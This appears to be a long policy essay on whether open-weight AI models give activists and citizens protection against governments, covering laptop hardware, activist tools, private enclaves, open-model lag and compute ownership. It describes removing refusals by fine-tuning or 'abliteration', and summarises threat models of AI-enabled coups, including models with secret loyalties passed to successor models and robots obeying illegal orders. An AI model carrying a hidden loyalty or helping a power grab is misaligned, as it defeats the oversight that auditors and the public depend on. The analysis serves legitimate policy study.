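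- Kimi K3 needs 2.8 trillion × 4 ÷ 8 = 1.4 trillion bytes, or 1.4 terabytes.
- A laptop with 32 gigabytes of memory can hold 32 billion × 8 ÷ 4 = 64 billion weights.

Kimi K3 would therefore fill the memory of about 44 such laptops. More compression won't make it fit on one, since the 1.56-terabyte file Moonshot published already uses about 4.5 bits per weight.

The figure of 64 billion is also a ceiling, because the operating system and the text the model is working on need memory too, and "4-bit" files tend to store some weights with more than 4 bits. In *Qwen3.6-27B*, Willison (2026) describes running a model from the Chinese company Alibaba that has 27 billion weights. At 4 bits each, these should take 13.5 gigabytes, but the version he ran takes 16.8. At that rate, 32 gigabytes would hold about 51 billion weights with nothing else running.

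Models of this size have become surprisingly good. In August 2026 Alibaba released a successor, Qwen 3.8 27B, which also reads images. The investor Tunguz reports in *Birds Don't Fly Like Planes, Neither Does AI* that it scored 52 on a widely used index of model ability, one point above GLM-5.2, a model about 28 times its size. Willison wrote that a year earlier it would have competed with the best closed models. A good laptop can therefore run a model much closer to the frontier than the comparison with GPT-4 suggests.

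The drawback is that the model is slow. Tunguz explains that a small model has memorised less, so it has to work out more of the answer. Willison complains in the title of his review that the model "defaults to wildly overthinking things". A programmer who writes the blog Pedal Assist Coding tried it on a desktop Mac with 64 gigabytes of memory and found that some work took 15 to 20 times as long as it would have taken Claude Sonnet, one of Anthropic's cheaper models.

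Reports from everyday use are also more modest than the index score. Georgi Gerganov, a leading developer of software for running models locally, used the earlier Qwen3.6-27B almost daily for six weeks. In a comment that Willison (2026) reposted, he called it helpful for small, mundane tasks but "nothing really impressive".

This may be enough for the journalist. She can leave the computer sorting leaked files overnight, and a second pass costs her only electricity. People are worse off if they need a quick answer or an agent that can carry out a long task without losing track of it.

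A group can share better equipment. In June 2026 Gladstein wrote that the Human Rights Foundation and a software company called Finite were running a model on about $4,500 of equipment that could serve a dozen people, with no outside company involved. That comes to $375 per person, which many small organisations could afford, but sharing a machine also means the police have only one to find.

### What activists have done with it

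Gladstein's November essay opens with an imagined dissident in Iran, India or Thailand who has until dawn to plan a protest. She downloads an AI assistant, runs it on her laptop and gets the word out in time. He later concedes that local AI is still at an early stage. Anyone can run a small model on a phone, he says, but such models are too weak for the personal agents that activists need. This is a serious limit, because many of the people he wants to help don't own a powerful laptop.

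The Human Rights Foundation has supported the idea with grants and training. Its first eight grants, described in *HRF Announces Support for Projects Advancing AI for Individual Rights* (2025), included ones for Maple, an encrypted AI assistant, and OpenCode, a coding agent that people can run on their own devices. In 2026 it began holding three-day "Agent Camps", where specialists teach activists to use agents. Gladstein says the foundation has worked with dozens of prominent advocates over the past year, including Srdja Popovic from Serbia, Roya Mahboob from Afghanistan and Leopoldo López from Venezuela.

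The Human Rights Foundation's *Announcing the Winners of AI Hack for Freedom II* (2026) describes the three winning projects from a weekend hackathon in Nashville in May 2026, where eight activists built software with help from developers. A team led by the Bolivian activist Jhanisse Vaca-Daza made Tarkus, which prepares lessons for workshops on nonviolent resistance and shows the trainer where students are struggling. Anaïse Kanimba's team made Zuka, which lets Rwandan dissidents publish videos through an invented face and voice. Mahboob's team made Roshan, a tutor for Afghan girls whom the authorities have shut out of school, with preloaded lessons so that it can work offline. Roshan was still in testing, and Mahboob planned to offer it to 2,000 students.

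These are real tools, and people with little technical training did much of the building. There is less evidence of the tools' effects. The foundation describes what activists made and how fast, but gives no figures on whether Zuka has kept anyone out of prison or Tarkus has made a protest more effective. The clearest result comes from a disaster relief project that nobody was trying to stop. After an earthquake in Venezuela, Isabelle Hirs of the Rising Tide Foundation used an agent to build a website and an application system for an emergency fund, which approved ten grants within a week. Such a fund might have taken much longer without AI.

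It is also unclear how much of this work needed open weights. Gladstein wrote in November that products from Anthropic and OpenAI "are not an option" for activists. Yet the Human Rights Foundation's *How AI Agents Are Empowering Human-Rights Defenders* (2026), which he wrote in July, says that activists using its system can choose between a closed frontier model and a more private one. In June he had explained that activists could first try an agent running on a frontier model for harmless or fun projects. It makes sense for activists to choose a model by how secret the task is, much as they already decide what to put in an email and what to send through Signal. But because they could use closed models, the foundation's successes are better evidence that AI helps activists than that open models do.

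Gladstein also says in the July essay that the latest open-weight models are all that any activist needs. If so, activists don't need frontier models. But the strongest open-weight models are about the size of Kimi K3, so most activists will have to run them on somebody else's computer.

### Censorship inside the weights

Running a Chinese model at home keeps the user's questions away from the Chinese government, but the government's influence on the answers is already in the model's weights. The Human Rights Foundation warns that Kimi K3 can reproduce censorship and propaganda from its training wherever it runs.

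How hard this is to fix depends on what the developer did. If a model contains information about the Tiananmen Square massacre but was trained to refuse questions about it, fine-tuning can remove the refusal, as Perplexity did with DeepSeek's R1. Another method, "abliteration", finds the internal pattern associated with refusals and edits the weights to suppress it. Maple offers a version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash with its cybersecurity refusals removed. This shows that outsiders can alter a recent model and keep it useful, though its answers about Chinese politics may be as evasive as before.

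If the developer left a subject out of the training data, the model has no hidden answer to uncover, but the user can give it documents to read, as the journalist is already doing. A slant is harder to deal with, because a reader who does not already know the subject may not notice that a summary has left out the police, whereas anyone can see a refusal. Nobody can be sure of having removed every such bias, but asking a model from another country the same question is an easy check. In summer 2026 Meta and Nvidia both released open-weight models meant for agents on personal computers, so a laptop owner does not have to rely on Chinese ones.

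How much the censorship matters depends on which government the user fears. An American who wants to know whether a president's emergency order is lawful may lose little from a model that is evasive about Tiananmen. But an activist in Hong Kong opposes the government that shaped the model. Other governments may want the same influence. In 2026 Russia passed a law to support domestic models that uphold "traditional Russian spiritual and moral values", and the Kremlin has proposed blocking foreign services such as ChatGPT and Claude.

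### Private cloud services

Some companies run large open models for people who cannot afford the hardware, using a trusted execution environment, or enclave. This is a protected part of a computer, designed so that even the machine's owner cannot read what is in it. The user's software encrypts a question so that only the enclave can decrypt it. The model answers inside the enclave, and the reply comes back encrypted. The hardware can also produce a signed statement of which program it is running, so the user's software can check that the company has not swapped in one that keeps copies of the conversation.

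Maple makes strong models easy to use, and Lee recommends it to readers with no technical knowledge. It offers Kimi K3.1 Pro among other models, and the plan Lee chose costs $20 a month. Maple also accepts Bitcoin, so a careful user who can obtain some anonymously does not have to reveal a name. Another service, PayPerQ, does not require an account.

A working enclave protects well against logging and legal demands, because a company that cannot read its customers' questions cannot hand them over. But the Human Rights Foundation, which funds Maple and so is not hostile to such companies, cautions that this secrecy is the companies' own claim and depends on how well they have designed the enclave and the encryption. Even a perfect enclave may let the operator see when a customer connected and from which network address, which could be enough to identify them.

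An agent can also leak what the enclave protects. In June, Gladstein wrote that his foundation still aimed to move the server running its activists' agents into an enclave, so that nobody could see what they were doing. Until that happened, the people running the agent software might be able to read an activist's questions, even though the model's operator could not.

Enclaves protect users less against being cut off than against being watched. A government can close a private cloud company or seize its servers as easily as it stopped Anthropic. But when the weights are public, a company in another country can offer the same model, perhaps within days. No other company could have offered Fable 5 without Anthropic's permission. Users of open models in the cloud are therefore safest when many companies in several countries host the models and users can still reach those companies from their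 own country.

A user can also combine a local model with an enclave. *HRF's AI for Individual Rights Newsletter 5*, from the Human Rights Foundation, rates fully local use as the most private option but notes that it limits people to smaller models. Maple has announced an agent that would do small tasks on the user's device and send heavier ones to an enclave. A journalist could work the same way, keeping her sources' names on her laptop and using the larger model for research that would do less harm if the enclave failed to protect it. If the service closed or the connection went down, she would still have the smaller model.

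## Whether open models break a government's exclusive access

Running a private model at home protects a journalist, but the officials she is investigating may have a much better model that nobody else can use. Advocates hope that wide access will also prevent officials from having this exclusive advantage. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), which Tom Davidson discussed in his interview, gives the most detailed account of what officials could do with it.

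### Three ways AI could help a coup

Between 1950 and 2010, soldiers and other elites carried out more than 200 successful coups. Coups are rare in mature democracies because soldiers there stay loyal to democratic institutions and expect their colleagues to do the same, but replacing those soldiers with AI would remove that protection. The systems Forethought describes would outperform top human experts at weapons design, hacking and political strategy, and could also control robots. No model was close to having these abilities in April 2025, but Forethought noted that many researchers and industry leaders thought them plausible within five or ten years.

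One danger is that AI systems in the army or the civil service will obey a single leader. Forethought imagines a military that buys robot soldiers during a standoff with a rival power. Everyone is in a hurry, and the head of state, as commander-in-chief, wants the robots to follow his orders. The developers train them to obey both the law and the head of state. Nobody settles which comes first, so in some circumstances the robots will carry out an illegal order.

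AI systems could also have secret loyalties. Suppose the head of an AI company replaces his research staff with AI that follows his instructions, then tells it to make the next generation of models secretly loyal to him. Those models do the same to their successors. Years later, the army buys equipment that these models designed, and its inspectors find nothing wrong.

Exclusive access is dangerous even if the army uses no AI. Forethought expects fewer organisations at the frontier because training costs keep rising, the first company to automate its own research could pull away from the rest, and a government might merge the leading projects for security. It also expects fewer people inside each organisation to have full use of the best model, because companies will restrict dangerous abilities and need fewer human researchers. Executives could still insist on an unrestricted version, and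 a president could demand one on national security grounds. This could be the same model everyone else uses, without the safeguards that make it refuse their requests, so a president wouldn't need a secret laboratory.

With such an advantage, a small group could hack the army's automated systems or have robots build weapons in secret, with no workers to raise the alarm. It could also outmaneuver its opponents in an ordinary power grab by finding loopholes in the constitution and tailoring its propaganda. Plotters have succeeded with a few battalions when they could stop the rest of the army from intervening, so the group would not have to defeat the whole army.

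### Which of these dangers wide access reduces

Wide access to AI does not stop military robots from obeying someone who is trying to seize power. To address that, Forethought proposes rules for the military, such as training the systems to refuse illegal orders and dividing command so that nobody controls enough of them to stage a coup. A legislator could use an open model to study the contract for the robots, but would still need the votes to change it.

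Wide access might help a little against secret loyalties. Forethought fears that auditors will miss a hidden loyalty because their own AI is weaker than the developer's, so it helps if auditors have capable models. Publishing a model's weights also lets more people search it for hidden loyalties. But an army is unlikely to publish the weights of the models in its weapons, and Forethought wants auditors to see the training data and code as well, which most open-weight developers keep to themselves. A popular open model could also have a hidden loyalty, which would spread to everyone who downloads the model.

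Wide access directly addresses the danger of exclusive access by letting different groups keep one another in check. Ending exclusive access would also indirectly reduce the other dangers, because a president with exclusive access to an AI adviser could ask it how to get loyal robots into the army.

The value of wide access depends on what the plotters are doing. If they are exploiting a loophole in the constitution, a model that is a few months old may be good enough for a court or an opposition party to spot it. Hacking is harder to counter with a weaker model, because defenders have to find and fix a flaw before the plotters use it, and the plotters' model may find flaws that the defenders' model misses. No model is much use against a hidden weapons factory without information from inspectors, satellite pictures or a leak.

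### Forethought's proposal for sharing AI abilities

Forethought recommends sharing frontier AI widely, and says that making every ability public would do the most to prevent exclusive access. But it doesn't recommend releasing everything, because terrorists and hostile states could use some of the abilities. It would share each type of ability differently, which a developer cannot do by publishing the weights of one general-purpose model.

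| Ability | Who should have it, according to Forethought | Who gets it if a developer publishes the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Strategy, persuasion and office work | The public where possible, or else many groups, including all political parties, auditors and foreign governments | Everyone |
| Hacking | People who secure critical systems, then others | Attackers and defenders at the same time |
| AI research | The developer's employees and outside auditors | Everyone, including people who want to build a model with a secret loyalty |
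| Weapons development | A restricted group, with several government bodies overseeing it | Everyone |

Forethought strongly advises against giving a dangerous ability to a single person or group. Giving it to nobody is safe only if the safeguards hold, since a person who got around them would have exclusive access. Forethought prefers that several trusted institutions share such abilities and monitor each other's use. It also wants developers to train models to refuse to help with coups, but anyone who has the weights can undo that training.

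Open weights have an advantage over this plan because officials cannot take them back. A president seizing power could cancel the auditors' access to a closed model. Forethought admits that a powerful leader could remove many of its protections, and hopes that other powerful people would resist. Even if they failed, people could keep using downloaded copies of an open model. But Forethought points out in an appendix that sharing a model may not be enough if one group has most of the compute needed to get the best results from it.

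### How far behind open models are

Open weights can end a government's exclusive access only if the best open-weight models are close to the government's own. Hacking is one of the abilities that Forethought worries about most, and the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured the capability lag there. The July 2026 results are in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

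AISI gave the models five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, which ranged from ones needing only some technical background to ones needing ten or more years of experience in cybersecurity. Zhipu's GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model at hacking when AISI ran the tests, did about as well as the best closed models released four months before it. AISI also had models attack a simulated company network of about 20 machines, in a sequence of 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a closed model released almost seven months earlier. AISI therefore estimated that open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed ones, down from six to ten months for most of 2025.

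AISI considers the network tests weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. The simulated networks also had no active defenders. The open models might have done slightly better if AISI had tuned its set-up to suit them, and the results cover only hacking. AISI also cautioned that the results do not show whether open models would match the large jump in hacking ability that two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made in April.

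By September an open model had much of the hacking ability that had distinguished Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Anthropic had described Mythos Preview as the first model that could build sophisticated attacks from start to finish on its own. It gave the model only to selected partners, through Project Glasswing, so that they could find and fix flaws before attackers had a similar model. About five months later, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that Zhipu's new open-weight model, GLM-5.3, could also build complete attacks on its own. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Zhipu, but US government testers rated GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model at hacking.

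GLM-5.3 is the clearest case so far of an open model ending exclusive access, though a company and its partners held that access, not a government. Anthropic's Mythos Preview already had a rival in April, when OpenAI began selling GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 came out much sooner than GLM-5.3, but the US government can give orders to OpenAI and Anthropic but not to Zhipu, the developer of GLM-5.3.

GLM-5.3 did not close the gap. In October, Barry of the research group Epoch AI found in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that it matched the scores of the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. Epoch AI also tracks general ability, where it put the average lag at four months for January to May 2026, up from three between January 2023 and October 2025. For each day, it took the best open model available and counted back to the last time the leading closed model was not significantly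 better. If Epoch AI had required the open model to score higher, the lag would have been six months.

Even six months may understate the lag, because open models tend to do worse on private tests, whose questions developers cannot practise on. *How far behind are open models?*, a study of 17 tests, found a lag of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. Raschka's estimate of three months for Kimi K3.1 Pro is therefore optimistic. The private tests are probably a better guide to how open models would perform in a political crisis, because the tasks will not resemble published test questions.

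All these studies compare open models with closed ones that outsiders can test. Forethought notes that companies already use new models internally for months before releasing them, so a government with access to an unreleased model would have that additional head start. If the best publicly available closed model is six months ahead of the open ones, and the government's model is two months ahead of that, the open models are eight months behind the government's.

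### What a lag of six months means

The same lag matters more when AI is improving faster. If ability doubles every *D* months and open models are *L* months behind, the leader is ahead by a factor of 2 to the power of *L/D*. A six-month lag therefore puts the leader ahead by a factor of about 2.8 if ability doubles every four months, and by a factor of 8 if it doubles every two months.

| Lag of open models | Ability doubles every 8 months | Every 4 months | Every 2 months |
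|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.3 times | 1.7 times | 2.8 times |
| 6 months | 1.7 times | 2.8 times | 8 times |
| 9 months | 2.2 times | 4.8 times | 23 times |

Researchers often measure a model's ability by its time horizon, the length of the tasks it can complete at a given success rate, counted in the hours a human expert would need. If an open model can manage a ten-hour hacking job, a gap of 2.8 times means the leading closed model can manage a 28-hour job, and a gap of 8 times means it can manage an 80-hour job. If a plot requires a 50-hour job, for example, the defenders' chances depend on whether their model can handle 50 hours too, so a gap of 8 times doesn't make the side with the closed model eight times as likely to win.

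Recent measurements are close to the middle column. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* quotes AISI's estimates that time horizons in hacking were doubling every eight months as of November 2025 and every 4.7 months as of February 2026. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat the faster trend. The Decoder reports that a similar study by Lyptus Research found a doubling time of 5.7 months and an open-model lag of the same length, which means a twofold gap in time horizons.

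The Lyptus study also found that running an older model for longer can make up for its age. When the researchers let GPT-5.3 Codex process ten million tokens (pieces of text) per task instead of two million, its time horizon rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5, a factor of 3.4. That is more than the factor of 2.8 in the example above, so an opposition party with an older model could catch up this way, provided that it could afford the compute and the government didn't do the same.

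There is now evidence that progress is approaching the speed in the right-hand column. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewing about fifteen employees and studying internal data, including results for unreleased models. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. If ability had been doubling every four months, it would now be doubling every two months, and a six-month lag would leave an 8-fold gap instead of a 2.8-fold one.

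This conversion is rough because METR measured growth in an index that combines many tests, and a given number of points on it may not always mean the same multiple of ability. The estimate is also uncertain. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times the old pace. When METR included models from all developers, it estimated 1.4 times the old pace, which would make the gap after a six-month lag about 4.3 times.

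The cause of the acceleration is also a problem for open models. METR tentatively estimates that AI's help with research accounts for about 80% of it, and Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent more acceleration over the next year. Companies can do this research with their best unreleased models, which open developers cannot use. If closed models started doubling in ability every two months while open models, six months behind, continued to double every four, the gap in ability would grow from 2.8 times to about 23 times in a year. The open models would then be only nine months behind, so the lag in months would badly understate the change.

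So far, open developers have kept up better than that. Epoch's general lag was only about a month longer in early 2026 than before, although METR's figures suggest that Anthropic had already sped up. Open developers may have kept up partly by distilling closed models. But they couldn't distill a model that a government kept secret, so today's lags may be a poor guide to the case that matters most. Forethought thinks that merging AI development into one government project could create a lead of many years.

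Opponents of a power grab might not know how far behind they were. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's models had crossed its early-warning threshold for automated research by mid-July, although METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because it could help competitors. Forethought wants developers to disclose what their internal models can do, so that other institutions can prepare. Open weights can't replace this disclosure, because they reveal only what the published model can do.

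### Whether wide access helps small groups of plotters

Wide access could weaken any one group's advantage and still make coups more likely, by giving more groups a chance at one. *How should we update on AI-enabled coups post-Mythos?*, a May 2026 essay on the EA Forum, makes a version of this argument. The writer expects other companies, and eventually open models, to match Mythos Preview's hacking ability. That will shrink the "minimum viable coalition" for targeted political disruption, because a small group will be able to carry out coordinated attacks faster and with less expertise.

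The essay describes how this might happen. A small group gets privileged or early access to AI that is good at hacking, uses it to find weaknesses in politically important systems, and attacks them during a crisis, such as a disputed election. Institutions struggle to coordinate and the public loses trust in them. The group then uses its connections in politics, the bureaucracy or the security services to claim authority, while the defenders have uneven tools and information. The writer thinks Mythos makes the steps up to and including the attack more plausible.

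The later steps still depend on people. An anonymous hacker can cut a capital's power but cannot take command of its garrison, so the plotters who gain most from wide access are those who already have some authority, such as a colonel or a faction in the interior ministry. The scenario also assumes that the plotters have privileged or early access. Once everyone has the same model, they no longer have better tools than the defenders, though they still choose the time and the target.

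The essay praises Project Glasswing for giving defenders a head start, but it doesn't argue for exclusive access. It objects that one private company decides which institutions deserve the head start, and it warns that plotters might pressure or infiltrate whoever controls the best model.

One commenter replied that exclusive access is the greater danger. The commenter draws on the political scientist Naunihal Singh, who sees a coup as a coordination problem in which soldiers tend to join the side they expect to win. The commenter compares Mythos to a radio station in Libya in 1969, when Muammar Gaddafi and his fellow officers seized power. Officials and their challengers both have a reason to capture such an asset, and that reason grows stronger the longer the asset stays unique. Wide access removes that reason and makes each secret flaw less valuable, since defenders can find it too. The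 commenter adds that skilled young hackers can already break into important systems with ordinary tools, and that break-ins rarely decide the outcome.

The point about a unique asset is persuasive, and it applies more strongly to a model a government keeps for itself than to one a company shares with partners. The claim that flaws will quickly lose their value is more doubtful, because a flaw remains useful until people install a fix. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarises an October 2026 experiment on the Firefox web browser in which GLM-5.3 used security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users to build working attacks for about $1,000 each. A provincial election office may take weeks to install updates that a large bank can install quickly.

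The balance probably differs between countries. In the United States or China, where the frontier developers are, a government could plausibly get a model that nobody else has, and wide access would reduce that advantage. Most governments have no frontier developer to take over, so they have less exclusive access to lose. A commenter on the essay guessed that the countries most at risk from AI-assisted takeovers are those with weak states, infrastructure that depends on a few computer systems, and poor civilian control of the army. In such a country, an open model released abroad could give a colonel hacking abilities that the government has too few skilled people to defend against.

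## Who keeps the computing power

Even if open models caught up completely, a government might have thousands of times as many chips to run them on as its opponents, and publishing a model's weights would not change that.

### What extra chips can do

Extra chips let an organisation train the next model, run more copies of the current one, and give each copy longer to work on a problem.

Models improve fairly predictably as developers put more compute into training them, a pattern researchers call a scaling law. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. The largest training run it knows of, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ arithmetic operations (FLOP). Developers also have to run experiments before the final training run. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), experiments and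 other research used most of OpenAI's development compute in 2024. Someone who downloads a finished model benefits from this work but still needs chips to improve it.

Copying an AI model's file is nearly free, but running each copy requires chips. In 2025 OpenAI used about half its compute to serve roughly a billion people and the other half for research and training. An organisation with the same compute and no customers could use all of it for its own purposes.

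Giving a model more time also improves its results, as the Lyptus study of hacking found.

### Amodei's exchange with Gavin Baker

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, raised the objection about chips in August 2026 in an exchange with the investor Gavin Baker. Baker had said on the *All-In* podcast that people he trusted had heard Amodei predict that every private company except Anthropic could eventually disappear. Baker saw this as part of a vision in which only Anthropic and the US government would decide who could use very powerful AI. Anthropic's communications chief called the story "complete and utter nonsense", as Kahn (2026) reports in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*.

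Amodei answered on X that AI tends to concentrate power regardless of regulation, because of the scaling laws. Open weights "do help some", he wrote, but they are "nowhere near a sufficient solution", because they shift power somewhat towards whoever has the most chips, which he said means the frontier AI companies and perhaps the hardware providers. He would rather rely on fair institutions such as courts, which he said protect vulnerable people better than mob justice does. David Sacks replied that Amodei thinks frontier AI is too powerful to distribute, while Sacks and his allies think it is too powerful to centralise.

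Amodei has a commercial interest here, since Anthropic sells closed models and competes with companies that give theirs away. He is still right that weights are of limited use without chips. But he doesn't list governments among the main holders of chips, so his argument is about companies' advantage over everyone else. It applies to a state power grab only if the government can use the companies' chips. His preferred remedy is also least reliable during a power grab, because officials who want to escape the law will try to capture or ignore the courts.

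### Eight chips against 100,000

Suppose a civic group with eight chips and a security agency with 100,000 download the same model, and each copy needs eight chips to run. The group can run one copy, and the agency can run 12,500. A rich state could plausibly get 100,000 chips. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025, OpenAI alone was using the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s, an Nvidia chip that researchers use as a unit of compute.

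The table below assumes that all the chips are H100s, that each copy reads one page or one short message per second, and that both sides run their chips day and night. For training, it assumes that the chips reach 30% of their rated speed.

| Job | Civic group, 8 chips | Agency, 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Read a leaked budget of 50,000 pages | 14 hours | 4 seconds |
| Read one day's messages from 20 million people who send 50 each | 32 years | 22 hours |
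| Repeat Grok 4's training run | 3,300 years | 14 weeks |

The group gets through the budget overnight. The agency could have done it in four seconds, but that doesn't reduce what the group learns. However, only the agency has the computing power to keep up with the whole population's messages or train a large new model, so the two sides might have equal models only until the agency's next training run finishes.

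The agency can also make more attempts at a hard problem. If one attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *n* independent attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Suppose each attempt takes an hour. On a task with a 90% success rate, the group will probably succeed the first time, and three attempts raise its chance of success to 99.9%. On a task with a success rate of one in 10,000, such as breaking into a well-defended network, the group would need about 17 months to make 12,500 attempts. The agency can make them all in an hour, with a 71% chance that at least one works.

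This somewhat overstates the agency's advantage, because copies of the same model tend to repeat one another's mistakes. Extra attempts also help only if someone can recognise the successful one, which is easy with a break-in but hard with a political strategy. If the model cannot do the task at all, running 12,500 copies will not help.

### Where the larger fleet wins

For many tasks, such as drafting a complaint, translating a leaflet or reading a leaked budget, more copies of a model add little once it is good enough to do the work. A citizen's translation is no worse because a ministry can produce 12,500 others. For these tasks, open weights and a modest amount of hardware give citizens most of what they need.

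Other tasks are contests where the result depends on how much each side can do. In mass surveillance, an agency's reach grows with every chip it adds, and citizens cannot respond by running more copies of an AI model themselves. In June 2026, Amodei warned in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI could combine widely available information to infer intimate details of every citizen's life. US agencies can already buy data that people have shared with private companies, and he wants the law to stop them from analysing it in bulk.

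Encryption helps citizens against state surveillance more than AI does. It costs them almost nothing, and a state cannot read a well-encrypted message by running more copies of a language model. But encryption does not hide data that a company has already sold, and encrypted messages often still leave a record of who contacted whom.

Cyber conflict is also a contest, but a small defender can make it less unequal. A group with three computers and little software has a limited number of flaws to find and fix, and once it has fixed them, the agency's other 12,499 copies of the AI have less to attack. An opposition-run city cannot simplify its defences this way because it has old hospital systems, water pumps and thousands of employees. The agency can search all of these for weaknesses at once, along with those of every other city.

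Rules can turn a contest into something closer to a threshold task. If a court limits each side to one 30-page brief, the agency cannot overwhelm its opponent with filings, although it can still pick the best of many drafts. Amodei proposes a similar legal protection for anyone facing adverse government action, such as a regulatory penalty. They would have a right to AI at least as capable as the government may use in that action. To make the two sides equal, this right would have to cover computing time as well as the model, and judges would have to be able to enforce it.

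### Who owns the chips

Governments own little AI compute. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates ownership from chip sales, company accounts and analysts' reports. An older Epoch dataset, described in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), covers large known clusters and their locations.

| Group | Share of AI compute | What the figure measures |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle | 71% | Chips owned, end of 2025 |
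| Google alone | About 25% | Chips owned, end of 2025 |
| Chinese companies | Just over 5% | Chips owned, end of 2025 |
| Governments and universities worldwide | Under 20% | Large clusters owned, 2025 |
| All owners, on US territory | About 75% | Large clusters located there, March 2025 |
| All owners, on Chinese territory | About 15% | Large clusters located there, March 2025 |

The two figures for China differ partly because the datasets cover different machines and dates. The ownership figure also leaves out smuggled chips and compute that Chinese companies rent abroad. Both datasets are estimates, and neither can count secret government machines.

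Companies hold a growing share of computing power. Epoch AI calculates that the five American giants' share has risen from 63% in early 2024, and that the private sector's share grew from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025. Private clusters grew by a factor of 2.7 a year, compared with 1.8 for government and university clusters. Most public budgets cannot match what companies spend. OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026, and Epoch AI puts capital spending on AI across the industry at close to $1 trillion a year.

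Google may own more AI compute than all the world's governments and universities combined, though the comparison mixes two datasets. Critics who expect the state to keep a decisive advantage in compute therefore need an argument that doesn't depend on how much it owns.

The companies that own AI chips often rent them to others. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains that OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their compute from cloud companies. At the end of 2025, five leading developers were using the equivalent of about 6.1 million H100s. Google's share, a quarter of the world's compute, was about 5 million, which implies a world total of around 20 million. Roughly 70% of AI compute was therefore used for other work, such as choosing advertisements or serving ordinary cloud customers. A civic group could rent some of that compute, but a government could also requisition it without taking over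 a frontier developer.

### From owning chips to commanding them

A government that lacks chips can buy time on a company's machines, order the company to provide it, or seize the machines.

The simplest way for a government to get computing power is to buy it, though a company can still refuse or attach conditions. Anthropic could refuse the Defense Department because the department wanted to use its models in ways the company prohibited. A cloud company that only rents out chips has less reason to know what its customer is running, and a government that brings its own copy of an open-weight model needs only the chips.

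Emergency powers can make it harder for a company to refuse a government. The Defense Production Act, for example, lets the US president put certain government orders ahead of a company's other customers. *Open Platforms Beat Power Plays* describes the export-control order of June 2026 as a greater display of power than Anthropic's own sudden rule changes, which had also worried developers. The order made Anthropic switch off a model, but it gave the government no compute. Switching off a model takes minutes, but to run a surveillance programme on a company's machines, engineers would have to load the data, connect the systems and keep everything working for months. Each of them would have a chance to refuse or tell a journalist.

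The United States has taken over private industries before. President Wilson put the railways under federal control in December 1917, and the government returned them to their owners in 1920. In April 1952 President Truman seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. The Supreme Court ruled about eight weeks later that he had no power to do so, and he gave them back. The ruling is evidence that courts can stop a seizure, but the mills' own managers kept running them for the government until then, and eight weeks' control of a large fleet of chips might be enough to decide a disputed election.

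Data centres would be easier to seize than most things plotters might want, because they are large, cannot move, and need enormous amounts of electricity. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) points out that concentrated compute attracts regulators because it is easy to detect and belongs to a few companies. Those features would be just as convenient for a president who wanted to command it. Having several owners gives some protection, since each could go to court or shut its machines down, but five companies are not many to intimidate.

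Most governments have far less computing power to seize. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, cites a study that found public clouds with AI chips in only 30 countries. China and the United States together had 49 such cloud regions, and the rest of the world had 52. Most governments will never have the resources to build a frontier model from scratch, according to Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory*. Even rich countries depend on foreign companies. Kahn notes that the June order prompted the British government to study how losing access to American models would harm the country.

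The objection that a state would have more computing power than its opponents is weaker in a poor dictatorship than in the United States or China. A poor government may have to rent chips from a foreign company, which can refuse. The government's exiled opponents could rent from the same company and might afford more if they have rich donors, although the government would still have the police.

### Cheaper answers and pooled chips

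Advocates can reply that running AI models gets cheaper every year. Gomes cites a Stanford University finding that the cost of running a model as good as GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. He also cites Epoch AI's estimate that the price of reaching a given level of ability falls between 9-fold and 900-fold a year depending on the task, with about 40-fold typical for moderately difficult tests.

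If prices fall 40-fold a year, they drop by a factor of 12,500 in about two and a half years, and at 9-fold a year this takes a little over four. A small group might therefore be able to afford within a few years what the agency can do today. Part of the fall in price comes from cheaper chips, so a group that kept its original eight chips would gain less.

But the agency's costs fall too, so the ratio between the two stays at 12,500. Cheaper computing lets citizens do more threshold tasks but does not help them win contests. Gomes adds that the cost of running finished models is falling fastest, while training remains expensive. People who get cheap answers from a company's service still depend on that company.

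Citizens can also pool hardware. Reading documents is easy to divide because the AI copies don't have to communicate. 12,500 groups with eight chips each could match the agency. In Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project so far, people lent their computers to simulate proteins. At its peak, it was faster than the world's 500 leading supercomputers combined. Under the assumptions in the example above, the agency's fleet would be about 24 times faster than that peak.

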